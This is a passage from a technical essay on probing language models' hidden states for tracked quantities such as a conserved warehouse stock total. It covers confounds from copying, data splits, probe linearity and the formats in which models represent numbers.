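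To find the cause, the researchers trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes worked at the object's name and somewhat better at the box's number in the sentence describing the operation. They then erased this information by deleting the part of the hidden state that the probe's weights respond to. Erasing it at the object's name made the model include the removed object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box's number did not. The model therefore apparently didn't use the information at the box's number, even though it was easier to decode there.

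The model thus seems to attach a removal tag to the object, regardless of which box the object was removed from. Ordinary prompts don't reveal this, because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that the tag would cause three kinds of failure and tested 300 prompts of each kind. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

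| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, the prompt removes it from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, the prompt removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, and asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The example with the hat is debatable, because a human reader might also decide that the instruction had the box number wrong and that the hat was gone. That explanation doesn't apply to the example with the two pills. Erasing the tag fixed about three quarters of the failures with the pills in both models, which is strong evidence that the tag causes those failures. But Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when an object was put back, so it must have some way to override the tag.

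### Tracking shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found models that do have the full state at every step. Their task was to follow shuffles of three or five objects. Each token stands for one shuffle aₜ, and the state is the combined effect of all shuffles so far,

sₜ = a₀a₁…aₜ.

The experiments mostly used Pythia-160M, which had already trained on ordinary text and was then fine-tuned on sequences of 100 shuffles to output the state after each one.

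Applying 100 shuffles one per layer would take about 100 layers. But shuffles can be grouped, since a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃), and Li and colleagues' "associative algorithm" uses this. Each layer combines neighbouring blocks, so after l layers the hidden state at a position contains the net effect of the latest 2ˡ shuffles. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles because 2⁷ is 128. Until a block reaches back to the start, the hidden state describes the block's net change rather than the current state. With bank accounts, a transfer of 10 from the first account to the second and another of 10 from the second to the third would combine into "first account down 10, third up 10". A probe for balances at that layer would fail, even though later layers would reach the right answer.

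Other models used a shortcut based on parity. Any shuffle can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. To find the parity of the current state, a model only has to count the odd shuffles, in any order, which takes just a few layers. These models computed the parity first and worked out the rest of the state by combining blocks. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm.

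They told the two apart with probes and activation patching. For the patching, they took two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. While the model processed one, they replaced its hidden states at one layer, from the start up to some position, with those from the other. They then checked whether the final answer changed to the other sequence's answer.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
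|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the state | Accuracy grows roughly exponentially with depth | The same |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails at every layer, or works only at the last | Works from an early layer |
| Interchange | The stretch that must be replaced grows exponentially with depth | Similar, but in middle layers it restores only part of the answer, without the parity |
| Longer sequences | Parity and state fail at the same length | The state fails first |

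Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a model uses it. Pretrained Pythia models tended toward the associative pattern and untrained ones toward the other, while GPT-2 models split about evenly. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which pattern a model showed. The same probe can therefore give opposite results on two models that do the task about equally well.

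Parity, like a total, is a single fact about the whole state. Some of the associative models tracked the arrangement of the objects accurately, but a linear probe could not recover the arrangement's parity at any layer. So a model can track a state without encoding every summary of it linearly.

### Why the two studies may differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects explains the difference. Their prompts mention the peach and the watch, so the model can find and copy those words when they are needed. Shuffle tokens don't name objects, and no earlier token contains the answer.

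Training is at least as plausible an explanation. The models that followed shuffles were trained to output the complete state after every step. The models in the boxes experiment were not trained on their task, and they only had to answer a question about one box at the end. Fine-tuning a model to list all seven boxes after each operation and then repeating the global probes would test the two explanations. If the probes then succeeded, named objects would not be the obstacle.

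The studies agree that transformers don't simulate events one at a time. Li and colleagues found that the models they studied combine many steps in parallel, and they saw no sign of step-by-step updating.

A model trained on every step may still fail to track the full state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on similar tasks. With four objects, the models got the parity right more than 99.7 percent of the time from the 17th shuffle on. Given the right parity, they chose the correct arrangement only about 8.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing among the twelve arrangements that share each parity. They had learned only the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the shuffles. Zhang and Li also prove that, for sequences of three or more steps, a model that ignores order can recover with certainty only properties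 that don't depend on order.

The same transfers give the same final account balances in any order, provided no rule blocks overdrafts. A model could therefore get every balance right by adding up the transfers at the end, without updating the balances after each transfer.

Recurrent networks provide an example of real updating because they have to carry information forward in a state of fixed size and can't look back at the text. Zhang and Li studied recurrent networks that partially tracked shuffles of five objects, narrowing the arrangement down to three possibilities. They replaced three to seven directions of the hidden state with values from another sequence. Over the next 50 shuffles, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of the predictions followed the other sequence's group of possibilities, correctly updated by each new shuffle. If a language model maintained a balance in one place, all its answers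 after a single edit to that balance should likewise start from the edited value.

### Static scenes

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, but for static scenes. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and fitted linear probes for six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Accuracy was 1.00 at all three reported layers. In a small subspace fitted to the spatial directions, adding the directions for "above" and "left" gave roughly the direction for "above and left". Such sums were off by about 6 degrees on average in that subspace, but by about 67 degrees in the full hidden state.

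To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the hidden state at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials (74.3 percent). It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 percent of the time for "right", 62 percent for "in front" and only 5 percent for "behind".

The edits affect the output, but they may not change an internal representation of the scene. The relation is a word in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting that word, and adding the direction for "above" may only make the word "above" more likely. The evidence would be stronger if an edit that placed the cup below the table also led the model to answer that the table is above the cup. Tehenan and colleagues note that they did not study movement, so their results do not show whether the model updates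 its representation.

### A total may not exist until someone asks for it

If language models mostly gather the relevant events when asked, rather than updating the world state as they read, their hidden states may not encode a total over that state during reading. For example, after five transfers between three accounts, a model may have encoded the transfers but not the balances or their sum. A probe for the total would then fail unless it found a copy of the opening figure, even if the model could answer correctly when asked.

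Asking for a total can cause the model to compute it. If the prompt ends with "The total in the three accounts is", a successful probe at "is" shows that the model can work out or retrieve the total when prompted. To show that the model was already tracking the total, the probe has to succeed before the question, in episodes where nothing in the text hints that the question is coming. This test is demanding, but probes for some aggregates might pass it. A running count, for example, may help predict the next word in a way that a sum of bank balances does not.

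## Why a conserved quantity is a difficult target for a probe

For example, an agent might move stock between three warehouses. In one episode, the prompt gives opening levels of 12 units in warehouse A, 7 in B and 5 in C, for a total of 24. Other episodes open with different levels and totals. At each step the agent orders one transfer and the environment confirms it. A researcher records the hidden state after every step and fits a linear probe, which predicts the total with an R squared of 0.95.

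That score could come from a model that never updates a stock level, or from one that updates all three levels but never adds them up. It could also come from a probe that only identifies which episode a hidden state belongs to. A model that represents the total may still not represent the rule that transfers leave it unchanged.

### The opening total is always right

Because transfers leave the total unchanged, a model that retains only the opening lines passes the test at every step. This is true even if the prompt never states the number 24, since a probe can add up the opening levels if the hidden state still contains them.

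Copying has misled researchers even with facts that do change. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, re-examined a 2021 study whose probe correctly predicted 75 to 76 percent of the states of seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each instruction affected at most two beakers, so 62.7 percent of the states were the same as the initial ones. In another 24.9 percent, a beaker that had started with liquid was now empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" alone. The probe was right in 86.8 percent of these easy cases and in 3.1 percent of the rest.

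When the total is conserved, copying its initial value gives the right answer in 100 percent of cases instead of 62.7 percent. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can follow gains, losses and transfers, discards any item whose final value equals its initial value. Applied to a conserved total, that filter would discard every warehouse episode.

Some episodes therefore need events that change the total. The size of the change should not appear in the text as a number. If the log reads "4 units lost", the hidden state may contain both 24 and 4, and a linear probe can do the subtraction itself. A better event is one whose effect depends on the current stock:

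| Event | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening levels | 12 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| The agent moves 3 units from A to B | 9 | 10 | 5 | 24 |
| Damp ruins half the stock in B | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

A probe reading of 24 now points to a copy of the opening total. A reading of 20.5 suggests that the loss was calculated from B's opening level of 7, and a reading of 19 requires B's level after the transfer, which was 10. One such reading could be a coincidence, but a consistent pattern over many held-out episodes with different transfers would be good evidence of tracking.

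The probe's training data must also include losses or deliveries. Without them, the opening total and the current total are the same label, so a probe may learn to decode the opening total even if the hidden state also contains the current one. It is safer to fit a separate probe for each total, on episodes where the two often differ. If only the probe for the opening total succeeds, the linearly decodable information at that position is a copy of the opening total.

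### A sum of decodable parts is decodable

Suppose the hidden state h does follow the three stock levels, and three linear probes decode them as a·h + a₀, b·h + b₀ and c·h + c₀. Adding the three formulas gives

(a + b + c)·h + (a₀ + b₀ + c₀),

which is itself a linear probe, and it predicts the total. If each level is linearly decodable, the total is as well, whether or not the model ever added the levels up.

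Fitting a separate probe for the total adds nothing. With centred data, a least-squares probe with a penalty λ on large weights has the weights

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where H has one row for each hidden state, y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. The same fixed matrix multiplies y whatever the labels are. Since the labels for the total are the sums of the labels for the levels, the fitted weights are exactly a + b + c, as long as all the probes use the same penalty.

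If the three probes are off by e₁, e₂ and e₃, the predicted total is off by e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The variance of this error is the sum of the three variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. If each probe has a typical error of 1 unit and the errors are uncorrelated, the total has a typical error of √3, or about 1.7 units. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the total has a typical error of 3 units.

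With transfers, however, errors tend to cancel. If the hidden state does not reflect a transfer of 3 units from A to B, the probes read 12, 7 and 5 instead of 9, 10 and 5. The errors of 3, −3 and 0 sum to zero, so the predicted total of 24 is correct. The total can therefore be easier to decode than any of the stock levels, and this is not in itself evidence that the model represents the total separately.

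R squared can mislead in the other direction. Suppose each of the three levels varies between episodes with a variance of 16, and each probe's error has a variance of 1.6, so that R squared is 0.9. If the levels and errors are independent, the total has a variance of 48 and an error variance of 4.8, so R squared is still 0.9. But if the researcher chooses opening levels whose totals have a variance of only 4, the summed probe's R squared drops to −0.2, even though its errors are the same as before. Reporting the error in units of stock as well would prevent this misreading.

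This algebra applies only to conserved quantities that are weighted sums of the parts. In *The Objective Decides*, which tests when physics models use conserved quantities, Liao and Cao (2026) treat linear ones such as momentum separately from nonlinear ones such as energy. For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the energy is x² + v², where x is the position and v the velocity. A linear probe on x and v computes px + qv + r. The states (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have an energy of 25, and the probe's outputs for them average r. Its outputs for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also average r, but their energy is 1. If opposite states are equally common, no linear probe on x and v can do better than guessing the mean energy.

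Liao and Cao found almost exactly this in a network whose hidden layer had only two dimensions. The layer stored the physical state, but a linear probe for energy reached an R squared of only about 0.003. In a network trained to predict the next state of a wave, a linear probe for energy reached 0.13. A high linear score for energy is therefore more informative than one for total stock, because the network must have computed something nonlinear. It may not have computed the energy itself, though, since a wide layer of nonlinear units can produce many functions of x and v that a probe can combine into x² + v².

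A separate representation of the stock total would be easiest to recognise at a layer that contains the total but not the levels. Li and colleagues reported a similar pattern in their shuffle experiments, where an early layer of some networks gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of about one third. Three of the six arrangements share each parity, so this probability would be expected if the layer encoded only the arrangement's parity.

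The equivalent test for the warehouses uses histories that have the same total but distribute it differently, such as 12, 7 and 5; 2, 4 and 18; and 8, 8 and 8. Within such a group, the researcher fits probes for the individual levels. If these fail at a layer where the total is decodable across groups, the probe for the total isn't adding up three decodable levels. Probes for the opening levels must fail too, because a copy of those levels would also add up to 24. Varying the distribution also stops the probe from inferring the total from warehouse A alone, which it could otherwise do because A tends to be full when the total is large.

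A model could fail this test and still represent the total separately, if the same layer also contains the levels. Decoding alone can't show whether it does, because the sum of the level probes predicts the total either way. A researcher would have to edit the supposed representation of the total without changing the levels, and see whether the output changes.

### Two hundred labels, not ten thousand

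Suppose a researcher collects 200 episodes of 50 steps each. That makes 10,000 hidden states, but the total is the same at all 50 steps of an episode, so there are only 200 independent labels. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has about twenty weights for every label. When trained on one hidden state from each episode, it can fit any 200 totals exactly, even random ones, provided those 200 hidden states are linearly independent.

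To fit all 10,000 rows, the probe also needs something that stays fixed within each episode. Suppose the changes from step to step lie within 3,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. In the remaining 1,096, each episode then has a constant vector, which might reflect the product's name or the wording of the prompt. If the 200 episodes' vectors are linearly independent, the probe can fit any 200 totals with its 1,096 weights on these dimensions, without using any information about stock.

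Hidden states contain enough information to identify their episode. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, and it found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. But the theorem also implies that two steps of the same episode almost surely have different hidden states, and it does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the episode. Training a probe to identify the episode would test this directly. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* ran the equivalent test on recordings of movement, and its classifiers identified every participant perfectly when recordings of the same person appeared in both the training and the test data.

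Splitting the data by step lets the probe exploit such signatures. If a random 80 percent of the steps go into training, a test step in the middle of an episode has a 96 percent chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, which has the same label. The probe can then score well by recognising the episode.

A dispute in neuroscience shows how large this effect can be. Spampinato and colleagues showed people 40 blocks of 50 images, with one class of object in each block, and reported that a classifier identified the class from electrical brain activity 82.9 percent of the time. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) re-analysed the data in *Training on the test set?* and found that classifiers tested on a person not in the training data were about 3 percent accurate, where chance is 2.5 percent. When they made new recordings with the classes mixed within each block, the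 classifiers could no longer identify the objects. But when they gave each block an arbitrary label and split each block's trials between training and test data, some classifiers recovered the labels almost perfectly.

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) replies that the mixed recordings were themselves unfavourable to classification, for instance because attention may have lapsed during long exposure to the images. This could explain why the real classes were hard to identify in those recordings, but not why the arbitrary labels were easy to identify. A conserved total closely resembles the arbitrary labels because it is constant within an episode and differs between episodes. In the EEG work, filtering out slow signals cut accuracy on the original data from about 93 to about 30 percent. Such a filter would not help with the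 stock total, because the total is itself constant.

A bad split can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probes a language model on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. At one layer, accuracy was 24.4 percent when a random split separated the members of a pair and 56 percent when each pair stayed together. Neighbouring steps in a warehouse episode have the same label, so putting them on both sides of the split raises the score.

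The remedy is to test on whole episodes that the probe has not seen. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and keeps all runs of the same task in the same split. Even then, the precision of the test depends on the number of episodes rather than the number of steps in each. With 40 test episodes, a useless probe whose reading is constant within each episode will typically have a correlation of about 0.16 with the total, either positive or negative. Treating the 2,000 test rows as independent would put that figure at 0.02.

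Researchers can estimate the score expected by chance by refitting the probe to shuffled labels, much as a control task uses random ones, but they must shuffle whole episodes. If they shuffle the 10,000 rows separately, three consecutive steps of an episode might receive totals of 24, 31 and 18, which a signature that stays constant through the episode cannot predict. The probe then fails on the shuffled labels, which makes its score on the real ones look impressive. If they instead give all 50 steps of one episode the total of another, a probe that relies on signatures will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

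Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used this method on voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. They shuffled the diagnoses among the people but let recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data. The AUC for the shuffled diagnoses was centred on 0.95, about the same as for the true diagnoses. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise people, and little or nothing about the disease.

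Even with correct splits, a probe for a constant total is tested only on differences between episodes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* shows that such differences may reveal little about a particular run. More than 99.93 percent of the comparisons behind the usual overall AUC were between different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only past failure rates, and no data from the run itself, reached an AUC of 0.945 overall but 0.5 among runs of the same task by the same model. For a total that never changes, all informative comparisons are between episodes. Losses and deliveries are needed here too, because they change the correct reading within an episode.

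### The total and the rule that it stays constant

The number 24 describes a single moment, while the rule describes how any two consecutive moments are related if only transfers occur between them. A model can get one right without the other. It might add up the opening levels incorrectly and get 25, but then correctly keep that total through 50 transfers. Another model might copy 24 from the prompt but assign the same probability to a later count of 27 as to a count of 24.

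A model can obey a conservation rule without representing it. If the model subtracts 3 from A and adds 3 to B, the levels it outputs will still sum to 24 because the changes cancel, even if it never computes the total.

One way to test for the rule is to give a language model text that violates it and measure the model's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text. Suppose that after the transfer of 3 units from A to B, a stock count gives 9, 10 and 3, with no explanation for the two missing units. A model that tracks only warehouse C would predict a 5 there, so its surprisal at the 3 would also be high.

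A cleaner test makes the individual levels unpredictable. Suppose staff rearrange the stock overnight without recording the transfers, and a morning count finds 10 units in A and 8 in B. If nothing entered or left the warehouses, C must hold 6. In a second version, a delivery of unknown size also arrives overnight, so C could hold a different number. A model that applies the rule should strongly favour 6 in the first version and favour it much less in the second. This result would show that the model can apply the rule when it reaches the count, but not that it tracked the total before then.

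Experiments with video models show why the comparison matters. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a model that predicts how simulated scenes develop, and measures surprise as the gap between the predicted and the actual future. Surprise rose when an object jumped to a random place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the test with 100 matched events per task and compared the jump with a harmless change of colour. On one task, the LeWorldModel network's surprise was about the same for both, so it was not specific to impossible motion. In the warehouses, a suitable harmless event would be an unusual but permitted transfer, such as moving all of A's stock at once.

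Surprise can even be greater for a possible event than for an impossible one. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a pair of videos for which three models made larger errors on the physically possible one, perhaps because only that video showed the objects moving. This risk is smaller with the two overnight stories because the probability of the same number, 6, is measured after nearly the same text.

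Researchers who watch only an agent's actions would miss some of its reactions. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), agents working on command-line tasks found a complete solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 percent. On another set of tasks, in over 90 percent of attempts they saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) similarly reports that many agents overlook unexpected events, such as an action that leaves the environment unchanged. An agent that keeps ordering transfers after two units disappear may therefore still have a hidden state that reflects the loss, so researchers should also examine its next-token probabilities and hidden states.

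## The assumptions built into a probe's design

Even when a researcher tests a probe for the total only on whole warehouse episodes it has not seen, several design choices affect what the result can mean. The probe is linear, and its target is the plain number of units, not a logarithm or a set of digits. Its input comes from one token and one layer, usually with the same weights at every step. The researcher has also assumed that the model represents the total, which is not obvious if the model had no reason to compute it.

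### Why the formula needs a restriction

The case against unrestricted probes comes from information theory. Let S be the text so far, R the hidden states that the model computes from it, and T the total in the warehouses. The mutual information I(T; R) measures how much R reduces the uncertainty about T. Calculation cannot add information about T, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).

If two different texts never produce the same hidden states, R also determines S. That gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), so the two quantities are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* reached its result about word vectors this way. The log of a warehouse episode determines the total exactly, so the hidden states do too, just as they determine how often the letter e occurs in the log.

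An ideal unrestricted probe would therefore recover the total from any model that preserves its input, even one that cannot add. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that recovering the input from hidden states is practical. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so their algorithm starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded hidden state, then moves to the next position. It exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position of a layer. The last hidden state alone also determines the prompt, but they offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the difficulty as computational.

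So when the text determines the total, a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. But the guarantee only ensures that hidden states differ, however slightly. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest hidden states in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were only 0.001 apart. A difference that small may be useless to a probe, and perhaps to the model's later layers.

*Information-Theoretic Probing* concludes that anyone who wants to estimate information should use the best-performing probe, however complex. The alternative is to ask how easy the information is to extract, but the paper leaves it to others to define ease of extraction precisely. Requiring the probe to be linear is a crude way to define it. The one good justification is that the next layer's attention and MLP modules also begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state.

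### What the linear representation hypothesis covers

Researchers often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known form, from 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not among the features it covers.

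Lee and Canby's group propose that each claim of linear representation should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if, for some W and b, Wh + b predicts it from the activation h with an expected error within a stated tolerance. That the model uses the feature is a separate claim. On this view, linearity must be tested for each total in each model, and results about sentiment or geography are little evidence that a total is represented linearly.

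According to Lee and colleagues, the theory's main proofs apply only to the last layer. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

The theorem of Saurez and colleagues applies more broadly, because attention also passes information between positions through linear maps. It assumes that a feature can be decoded through such a map M, meaning that for some vector φ, the number φᵀMh depends only on the feature's value, where h is the hidden state. If w = Mᵀφ, then two contexts with the same feature value have the same w·h, so their hidden states differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information relevant to the feature therefore lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

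The theorem assumes that a linear map can extract the warehouse total. Given that assumption, it implies that the same subspace serves every context, but it gives no reason to believe the assumption. An MLP can combine several weighted sums nonlinearly, so a model could use a total that no single weighted sum yields. Saurez and colleagues exempt features that work through nonlinear gating. In their experiment with a nonlinear output layer, the linear probe's success depended on the random seed. The probe failed in the run described earlier but succeeded in the runs where the network had arranged the numbers in a circular pattern.

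Even a sum of directions can defeat a linear probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that hidden states represent features linearly from the claim that a linear formula can get them back out. Suppose three quantities share two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. Projecting the hidden state onto the first direction gives

x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃,

so the other two quantities leak into the reading. If only one of the three is above zero at a time, a nonlinear decoder can still tell which one it is and how large.

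### What a successful linear probe leaves open

A linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes an experiment that passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. Even when the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. This is possible because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear combinations of an input can approximate almost any smooth function of that input.

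To tell such cases apart, they also ran the prediction in reverse, from the two numbers to the hidden state, and measured how much of the hidden state's variance the numbers explain. At a width of 1,024, the numbers explained about 20 percent for the random network, 78 percent for a network trained to report them, and 99 percent when training also penalised large weights. The forward probe's R squared was about 1 in all three cases. In DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, a linear probe recovered the positions of figures in drawn scenes with an R squared of 0.88, but those positions explained only 18 percent of the hidden state's variance, compared with 2 percent in an untrained copy.

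A low reverse score, however, is a poor reason to dismiss a decoded total. A language model's hidden states also encode grammar, topic and much else, and a direction that accounts for a tiny share of their variance can still determine the answer. The reverse test shows whether a quantity dominates the hidden state, but a model can track and use a quantity that doesn't.

The simplest check on linearity is to fit a small MLP probe alongside the linear one. If only the MLP succeeds, either the total is present in a nonlinear form or the MLP has computed it from the levels. It is usually worth changing the target before trying a more powerful probe. For example, relabelling the discs from black and white to "mine" and "yours" made the Othello board linearly decodable. For a total, the equivalent is changing the format of the number.

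### Numbers as logarithms and digits

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, probed LLaMA-2 and Mistral models as they read addition problems. The numbers had between two and ten digits, so the probes predicted their base-2 logarithms. R squared was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 percent of the true number.

Both results are possible because the numbers cover a wide range. When there are equally many numbers of each length, the logarithms have a standard deviation of about 8.6, and a probe that is typically off by 20 percent still has an R squared of 0.999. In the warehouses, 20 percent of 24 is about 5 units, which is as much as the damp destroyed. MLP probes were no more accurate than linear ones, so a simple nonlinear format probably doesn't explain the imprecision.

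Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found similar limits. Their linear probe on Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3 percent on artificial prompts and 19.06 percent on scientific papers. Comparing two separately decoded numbers was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15 percent of each other. A probe trained to classify which number was larger was 93.5 to 98.9 percent accurate across seven models. The models themselves answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so they apparently made little use of the information the probe decoded. A probe fitted to the change in the total may therefore detect a small loss of stock better than subtracting one decoded total from another.

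The earlier argument that a sum of decodable parts is decodable also fails if a model encodes only the logarithms of the stock levels. Adding the outputs of the three probes then gives the sum of the logarithms, which does not determine the total. Levels of 8, 8 and 8 and levels of 2, 4 and 64 both have base-2 logarithms that add up to 9, but their totals are 24 and 70.

A model can also calculate with individual digits even when a probe can decode the whole number. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the problem 5678 + 1234 and replaced the hidden state at the 6 with the one at the second digit of 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. A probe at that position can decode the number so far, 56 or 99, but the replacement affected the sum only through the single digit. In these models each digit is a separate token, so the exact total may be spread over several hidden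 states, each contributing one digit.

### A total stored as an angle

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 partly as positions on circles. They approximate the hidden state for a number a as

h ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)),

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term is a straight line, and each pair of cosine and sine traces a circle. They call the combination a helix.

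To test whether the models use a helix to represent numbers, the researchers changed the first number in an addition problem given to GPT-J, inserted a hidden state for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The real hidden state raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, while a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. Addition in GPT-J therefore depends mainly on the circles. For division by 5, rounded down, the helix did no better than the polynomial, so the useful format may vary with the task.

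A small example shows what circles do to a regression probe. Suppose the hidden state represents a total between 0 and 99 by two clock hands, one that goes round every 4 units and one that goes round every 25. No two totals put both hands in the same positions, so the hidden state determines the total exactly. It contains the cosine and sine of each hand's angle:

| Total | Hand with period 4 | Hand with period 25 |
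|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 24 | (1, 0) | (0.97, −0.25) |
| 76 | (1, 0) | (0.97, 0.25) |

These three totals have almost the same hidden state. Any weighted sum of the four entries goes up and down as the hands turn, while the total only rises, so the best linear regression over all 100 totals has an R squared of about 0.04. Its typical error is 28.3 units, compared with 28.9 for always guessing the mean.

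Two changes make the total decodable without a more powerful probe. The researcher can fit the probe to the cosines and sines of the angles, which requires guessing the periods. Or each total can be its own class. When the true total is n, a linear classifier can give total k the score

cos(2π(n − k)/4) + cos(2π(n − k)/25),

which is a weighted sum of the four entries and reaches its maximum of 2 only at k = n. The classifier needs training examples of every total. A model's output layer has the same form if each total is a single token, so the model could answer correctly from a hidden state on which a regression probe fails.

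Real models are less extreme, because the helix in which they represent numbers has a linear component. A regression probe will often recover the rough size of a total but miss the last digit. It may also fail at certain values. In GPT-J, number representations jump sharply at 100 along the direction in which they vary most, so a probe fitted to totals below 100 could misread a total of 104.

As with energy, a linear probe that recovers the cosine and sine of the total's angle is more informative than one that recovers a plain sum, because it cannot simply have added up the cosines and sines for the three warehouses. The cosine of a sum contains products of those terms, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

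### Which token and which layer

After a sentence such as "The agent moved 3 units from A to B", the model could represent the total at the 3, the B or the full stop. Decoding the total at one of these positions does not show that the model uses it there. Zhu and colleagues could decode each number in an addition problem at every later position, but replacing the hidden states at words between the numbers had almost no effect on the answer. The positions that mattered were the digits before layer 14 and the last token after layer 20.

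A probe's failure, like its success, applies only to the layer and token it reads. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, when GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the numbers to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them. A probe for the sum at that token should therefore fail in layer 8, even when the model goes on to answer correctly.

Researchers usually respond by trying many positions and layers, but reporting only the best score is misleading. For a useless probe tested on 40 episodes, the best correlation from 32 layers would average about 0.33 if the layers were independent, about twice the typical 0.16 for a single layer. Neighbouring layers are similar, so searching over layers inflates the score less than this, but searching over tokens as well inflates it further. Yuchi and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the layer on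 one set of held-out data and reporting the score on another. A researcher who shuffles totals between episodes to find the score expected by chance should repeat the whole search for every shuffle.

The layer where a probe scores best may not be the one that matters most. In Yuchi and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate probes for numbers in scientific notation were near the top of the network, perhaps too late to help the model compare them. Probes on the first three layers were inaccurate, but their average performance predicted which models gave better answers.

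Joining the hidden states from several tokens into one long input avoids having to choose a single token to probe. But the probe can then do more of the computation itself, such as subtracting a loss encoded at one token from an opening total encoded at another.

### One set of weights or fifty

Using one probe for all 50 steps of an episode assumes that the same direction represents the total throughout. The assumption is reasonable because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A later module that reads the total in a fixed way needs it in the same format at step 5 as at step 45.

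Training a separate probe for each of the fifty steps avoids this assumption. Each probe has as many independent labels as a single probe trained on all the steps, because a conserved total never changes within an episode. But all fifty could succeed even if the hidden state contains the opening levels in early steps and something else later. Success with one fixed probe is stronger evidence that the format is the same at every step, although a copied figure would be just as stable.

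A fixed probe can also fail for a trivial reason. Suppose the entry of the hidden state that represents the total drifts upwards by 0.5 at each step. A probe fitted at step 1 then reads a total of 24 as 43.5 at step 40, although it still ranks the episodes perfectly by total. Kutluozen and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they moved probes between two drawing styles. The correlation between predicted and true positions was still about 0.65 on average, but R squared fell as low as −58.8. After they rescaled the probe's output on half of the new data, R squared was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

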